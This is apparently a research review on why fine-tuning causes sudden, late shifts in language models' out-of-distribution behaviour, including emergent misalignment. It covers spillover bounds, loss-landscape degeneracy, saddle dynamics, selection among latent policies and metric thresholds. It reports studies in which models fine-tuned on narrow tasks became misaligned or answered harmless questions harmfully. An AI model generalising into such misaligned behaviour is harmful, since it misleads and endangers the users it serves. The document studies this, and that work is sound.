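A model's behaviour on unrelated questions can change without its weights moving very far. Zhang and colleagues recorded activations, the network's internal responses to a prompt, before and after fine-tuning. They used the 128 main directions in which activations shifted on the training prompts to reconstruct the shifts on evaluation questions. At the last token of each prompt, the reconstructed and actual shifts had a cosine similarity of about 0.7 to 0.9, where 1 means the same direction. Reconstruction worked best for questions whose activations overlapped with those of the training prompts before fine-tuning. Overlap with random directions was almost no help in predicting how well reconstruction worked.

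Awasthi, Gupta and colleagues, in *Local Edits, Global Spillover*, give a geometric explanation for such side effects, which they call fine-tuning spillover. Consider a linear model

f(x) = θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂

with both weights at zero. Suppose we fine-tune it to give 1 for the input (1, 0). Gradient descent raises θ₁ to 1 and leaves θ₂ alone. The output for (0.6, 0.8), which was not in the training data, rises by 0.6, while the output for (0, 1) stays the same. For (6, 8), the output rises by 6, even though that input is much further from the training example. What matters is whether the two inputs depend on the same weights, not how close together they are.

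In a nonlinear network, each fine-tuning example has a gradient that gives the direction in weight space in which its output changes fastest. Together, these gradients span the fine-tuning tangent space. If the weights stay close to their starting point, gradient descent moves them almost entirely within this space. Awasthi and colleagues define the tangent-space overlap, γ, by taking the direction in this space that least affects outputs on the other inputs. It is the typical size of the change in those outputs per unit of movement in that direction. They measure spillover as half the average squared change in the outputs and prove that

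spillover ≥ c × (γ × ‖r‖/σ)².

Here ‖r‖ is the size of the initial errors on the fine-tuning examples, σ is the greatest sensitivity of the outputs on those examples to the weights, and c is a constant. The weights must move a distance of at least roughly ‖r‖/σ to fit those examples. If γ is well above zero, that movement has to change the other outputs too.

Experiments with a linear model and a small attention network were consistent with this. Awasthi and colleagues trained each model on two populations of inputs, then fine-tuned it on a few relabelled examples from one. The side effects on the other population grew with the overlap between the two. Penalising movement away from the original weights reduced that movement, but the attention network's behaviour on the other population still changed a lot when the overlap was large.

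The theorem assumes squared error and few examples. It weakens as the dataset grows, because γ depends on the least sensitive of an increasing number of directions. Insecure-code training uses thousands of examples. Awasthi and colleagues also did not test large language models.

Spillover also fits the timing of late shifts badly. In the theorem's setting, errors on the fine-tuning examples shrink exponentially, so the weights move most at the start. Outputs on other inputs should therefore change mostly while the model is learning the task. DeepSeek-V3.1, however, had learnt most of the task before it became misaligned, so spillover may explain why its behaviour changed on other topics but not why it changed late.

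### Drifting along a flat valley

A run could instead change its OOD behaviour after the training loss has levelled off. The two-weight model described earlier shows that this is geometrically possible, because its OOD answer flips on a path where the ID loss stays at zero. But the gradient is also zero there, so something else, such as batch noise or weight decay, has to move the weights.

If valley drift is the cause, OOD behaviour should change while ID loss stays level, at no fixed time and in no fixed direction unless a steady force drives it. Qin and colleagues' question models fit this well, because their OOD accuracy swung back and forth while the training loss was almost flat. Emergent misalignment fits less well, because Zhang and colleagues found more misalignment at lower losses. Some of the late onsets in Schreiber and Goldstein's runs came after the model had learnt the whole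 task, but the loss may still have been falling then, since it can keep falling after the task score reaches its maximum.

Singular learning theory, developed by the mathematician Sumio Watanabe, offers a way to measure how flat a region is. It studies models in which many different weights can compute the same function. Its local learning coefficient, λ, describes how quickly the volume of nearby low-loss weights shrinks as we demand a loss closer to the minimum. If V(ε) is the volume of weights whose loss is within ε of the minimum, then, leaving out a logarithmic factor,

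V(ε) ≈ constant × ε^λ.

Three loss surfaces with two weights show how this works:

- For w₁² + w₂², the low-loss region is a disc whose area is proportional to ε, so λ = 1.
- For w₁², it is a strip whose width is proportional to the square root of ε, so λ = ½.
- For w₁⁴, the strip narrows even more slowly as ε falls, and λ = ¼.

A lower coefficient means a more degenerate minimum, one with more ways to change the weights without much effect on the loss. But the coefficient would not reveal the drift in the two-weight model, because λ = ½ at every point in that model's valley, including the point where the OOD answer flips.

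The coefficient is more useful for changes that also lower the loss. In Bayesian learning, which spreads probability over all possible weights, a region becomes more probable as its free energy falls. With n training examples, this is approximately

F = nL + λ log n,

where L is the region's average loss. Suppose one region has L = 0.50 and λ = 10, and another has L = 0.45 and λ = 50. With 5,000 examples, their free energies are about 2,585 and 2,676, so the simpler region is more probable. With 10,000 examples they are about 5,092 and 4,961, and the more accurate region wins. The switch comes at about 7,100 examples.

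Probability can pass from one region to another without following a path, so a barrier between them doesn't prevent this apparent sudden change of basin. Gradient descent has to follow a path, so Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, use the theory as an analogy and acknowledge that the general connection to ordinary training is not yet understood.

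Hoogland and colleagues trained two small transformers from scratch and estimated λ throughout training. For each estimate, they sampled weights near a checkpoint, favouring those with low loss, and measured how far the loss rose on average. A smaller rise gives a lower estimate. They then divided training into stages at the points where the estimate briefly levelled off.

For a language model with about 3 million weights, this gave five stages. The model first learnt which token tends to follow which, then common longer sequences. Over the next two stages it formed an induction circuit, which continues a pattern that appeared earlier in the text. The other model had about 50,000 weights and predicted numbers from examples in its input. It first learnt to give the best answer it could without using those examples, then learnt to use them, and later specialised in data like its training data.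 That last change is the closest to a shift in OOD behaviour. Training with other random seeds produced similar stages.

Most of the stages coincided with recognisable changes in behaviour or internal structure, so the coefficient seems to detect real changes in the model. But neither transformer was fine-tuned, and a stage is a period during which the estimate changes, not an instantaneous jump. Barez and colleagues point out that researchers have mostly matched the curve to known events after training and have not yet used it to predict a transition.

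### A component that grows slowly, then fast

A run can also shift late and quickly while its loss falls all the way. Suppose that the strength of some component of the network is the product of two weights, s = ab, and that the loss is lowest when s = 1:

L = ½(s − 1)².

If a = b and the training steps are very small, then da/dt = (1 − s)b and db/dt = (1 − s)a. The strength therefore changes at the rate

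ds/dt = a × db/dt + b × da/dt = (1 − s)(a² + b²) = 2s(1 − s).

When s is tiny, 1 − s is almost 1, so growth is roughly exponential, but it starts from almost nothing. It is fastest at s = 0.5 and slows down again near s = 1. With time t measured as the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate, the component grows as follows:

| Starting strength | Reaches 10% | Reaches 90% | Time from 10% to 90% |
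|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | t = 2.4 | t = 4.6 | 2.2 |
| 0.000001 | t = 5.8 | t = 8.0 | 2.2 |

A component that starts a thousand times weaker takes longer to begin its jump, but the jump itself takes no longer. If these were two fine-tuning runs tested at t = 5, one component would be at 96% and the other at 2%, although both runs follow the same course. Small differences between seeds or pretraining checkpoints could therefore change when a shift happens without changing how sharp it is.

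The run crosses no ridge, but the barrier formula used for pairs of models would still give about 0.05 between the start and end of the first run. This is because the loss falls slowly at first, so it stays above the values it would have if it fell at a constant rate. A test for barrier crossing should therefore check whether the loss rises along the straight line between the starting and final weights.

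The point a = b = 0 is a saddle, where the gradient is zero and the loss falls in some directions and rises in others. A run that starts near it moves away slowly. Barez and colleagues describe how deep linear networks can pass near a series of such saddles and learn a new component after each one, so the loss has long plateaus and rapid drops. The link to realistic transformers is less well established.

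The best-known example in language models is the formation of induction heads, the attention heads at the centre of an induction circuit. According to Barez and colleagues, Catherine Olsson and colleagues found in 2022 that these heads formed between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens into pretraining, as the models became sharply better at using earlier text. The overall loss curve showed only a small bump. In models with more than one layer, the transition came earlier when the researchers changed the architecture to make the circuit easier to form. This supports the idea that the timing of the shift depends on the growth of an internal mechanism.

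If delayed growth is the explanation, the component's strength should rise before behaviour changes, and the part of the loss that depends on it should then fall quickly. In the two-weight example, the loss drops from about 0.41 to 0.005 between 10% and 90%. A flat training loss would be evidence against this explanation unless the component mattered for very few training examples. Barez and colleagues also note that many attention heads can each develop gradually and still produce a sharp transition together, so there may be no single component that jumps.

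It is less clear that this process causes late shifts in LoRA runs, which include most of the misalignment experiments. LoRA also multiplies two sets of added weights, but it normally starts one at zero and the other at random non-zero values. With a = 1 and b = 0, the component in the example begins to grow at once and reaches 10% at about t = 0.1. A long delay before the shift would need another cause, such as an interaction between the added weights and the original network.

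### Choosing among policies the model already has

Training may also change which behaviour a model expresses without teaching it anything new. Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, built models to show this. Their study extends the ICLR 2026 workshop paper *Model Organisms for Generalization Resistance Under Distribution Shift*. They treat a model as a mixture of policies, each of which gives the probability of every response y to a prompt x:

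π(y|x) = w₁π₁(y|x) + w₂π₂(y|x) + …

The weights w are the policies' shares, which add up to 1. Training on rewards should raise the share of whichever policy gets the most reward on the training prompts, even if that policy behaves badly on other prompts.

The simplest experiment used the same multiple-choice questions under two labels, "Distribution: A" and "Distribution: B". A policy called Alice answers correctly on A and refuses on B, and a policy called Bob does the reverse. Each response begins with the policy's name, which shows which one the model is using. Gemma 3 1B, a small Google model, was fine-tuned on 1,500 examples, split equally between the two policies, until it used each name about half the time.

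They then trained it with reinforcement learning on questions marked A, rewarding only correct answers. Across five seeds, the model came to answer as Alice almost every time. Its accuracy rose from 40% to 63% on A and fell from 40% to zero on B, although the questions were the same. Training on B had the opposite effect. The final accuracy on A was close to the original Gemma model's 65%, so the model had kept its ability to answer such questions, and training had changed only when the model used that ability.

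The same thing happened with 20 policies, each of which answered on three of six labels. In another experiment, Barzdukas and colleagues used years as the labels. They built in three policies that answered questions up to 2024, 2025 and 2026 respectively and refused later ones. Only 5% of the examples came from the 2026 policy, but training on 2025 questions and then on 2026 questions raised its share to 96%. Accuracy on 2027 questions stayed at zero throughout.

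How suddenly a policy takes over depends on its initial share. Barzdukas and colleagues represent the shares by adjustable scores η and derive

dηᵢ/dt = wᵢ(rᵢ − R),

where rᵢ is the average reward of policy i and R is the average reward of the whole mixture. If there are two policies and one always earns 1 while the other earns 0, the better policy's share w changes at the rate

dw/dt = 2w²(1 − w)².

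A policy that starts at 1% takes about 47 units of time to reach 10%, then only 13 more to reach 90%. If it starts at 0.1%, it takes about 500 units to reach 10%, and still 13 more to reach 90%. A rare policy can therefore produce a much longer wait than the product of two weights does. The Alice experiment starts at 50%, where growth is fastest, so it shows a change of policy but does not test whether a late jump can occur.

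If policy selection causes a shift in an ordinary run, there should be signs of the new behaviour beforehand, and a suitable prompt should still bring out the old behaviour afterwards. The early-stopped Qwen3-235B partly fits, since malicious system prompts exposed misalignment that neutral sentences had not. Zhang and colleagues found a weaker sign. The harmlessness scores of misaligned models on individual questions had an average correlation of about 0.3 with those of the pretrained versions, which had received no safety training. Some of the bad behaviour may therefore come from patterns already present after pretraining.

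Answer length largely explained the rapid realignment that Rao and colleagues saw, so it does not count as another sign. They also found that misaligned models answered harmless questions badly, but the models' behaviour did not clearly change on StrongReject, a test of harmful requests. This is hard to reconcile with a single "harmful" policy that takes over on all kinds of question, though a policy could apply only to some.

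The policies in Barzdukas and colleagues' models are artificial, with explicit labels and usually explicit names. When they used English and Chinese reasoning to distinguish the policies, training on B did not make the model fully consistent on A. It sometimes reverted to English there and occasionally answered correctly. They changed the starting model, the task and the labels separately, but found it hard to combine these changes. The experiments show that selection can reverse OOD behaviour, but they don't show that real models contain such neatly separated policies.

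### Thresholds in the metric

Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues argued in 2023 that some abilities seem to appear suddenly in larger models only because the metric has a threshold. Suppose an answer counts as correct only if all ten of its tokens are right. If each token is right 80% of the time, independently of the others, the whole answer is right 11% of the time. At 90% per token it is right 35% of the time, and at 99% it is right 90% of the time.

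Rao and colleagues' test counts an answer as misaligned if a language model scores it below 30 out of 100 for alignment and above 50 for coherence. If the average alignment score fell steadily from 40 to 20, with a standard deviation of 5 and every answer coherent, the share of misaligned answers would rise from 2% to 98%. More than two thirds of that rise would come while the average fell from 35 to 25. The coherence threshold can also make the share of misaligned answers fall when a model gets worse, because incoherent answers don't count as misaligned.

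If the threshold is the whole explanation, a continuous measure should show no jump. Betley and colleagues' Qwen coding model shows none, but Park and colleagues' malice score does jump, and so does the gap in DeepSeek-V3.1, which is an average of scores with no cut-off. Barez and colleagues also point to sharp transitions in the losses on single examples and in internal representations.

Rao and colleagues argue that alignment has no continuous and well-calibrated measure to fall back on. One alternative is to compare everything a model might write, without scoring it as good or bad. Arnold, Schäfer and colleagues (2024), in *Phase Transitions in the Output Distribution of Large Language Models*, do this with measures such as the total variation distance,

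D(p, q) = ½ × Σ |p(x) − q(x)|,

where p(x) and q(x) are the probabilities of the text x before and after some change. If there are only two possible answers and their probabilities go from 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.2 and 0.8, the distance is ½ × (0.7 + 0.7) = 0.7. To find abrupt changes in training, they average the outputs over several checkpoints on each side of a given moment and look for peaks in the distance between the two averages.

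Arnold and colleagues applied the method to the pretraining of Pythia models and found rapid changes at different times for different prompts. A smooth average over many questions can therefore hide sudden changes on individual ones, which is the reverse of Schaeffer and colleagues' concern. But a peak doesn't always mean that a model has adopted a new rule. When Arnold and colleagues gave trained Pythia models a bare number as the prompt, the output changed sharply as the number went from 2020 to 2021, probably because the models represent numbers up to 2020 as one token and larger ones as two.
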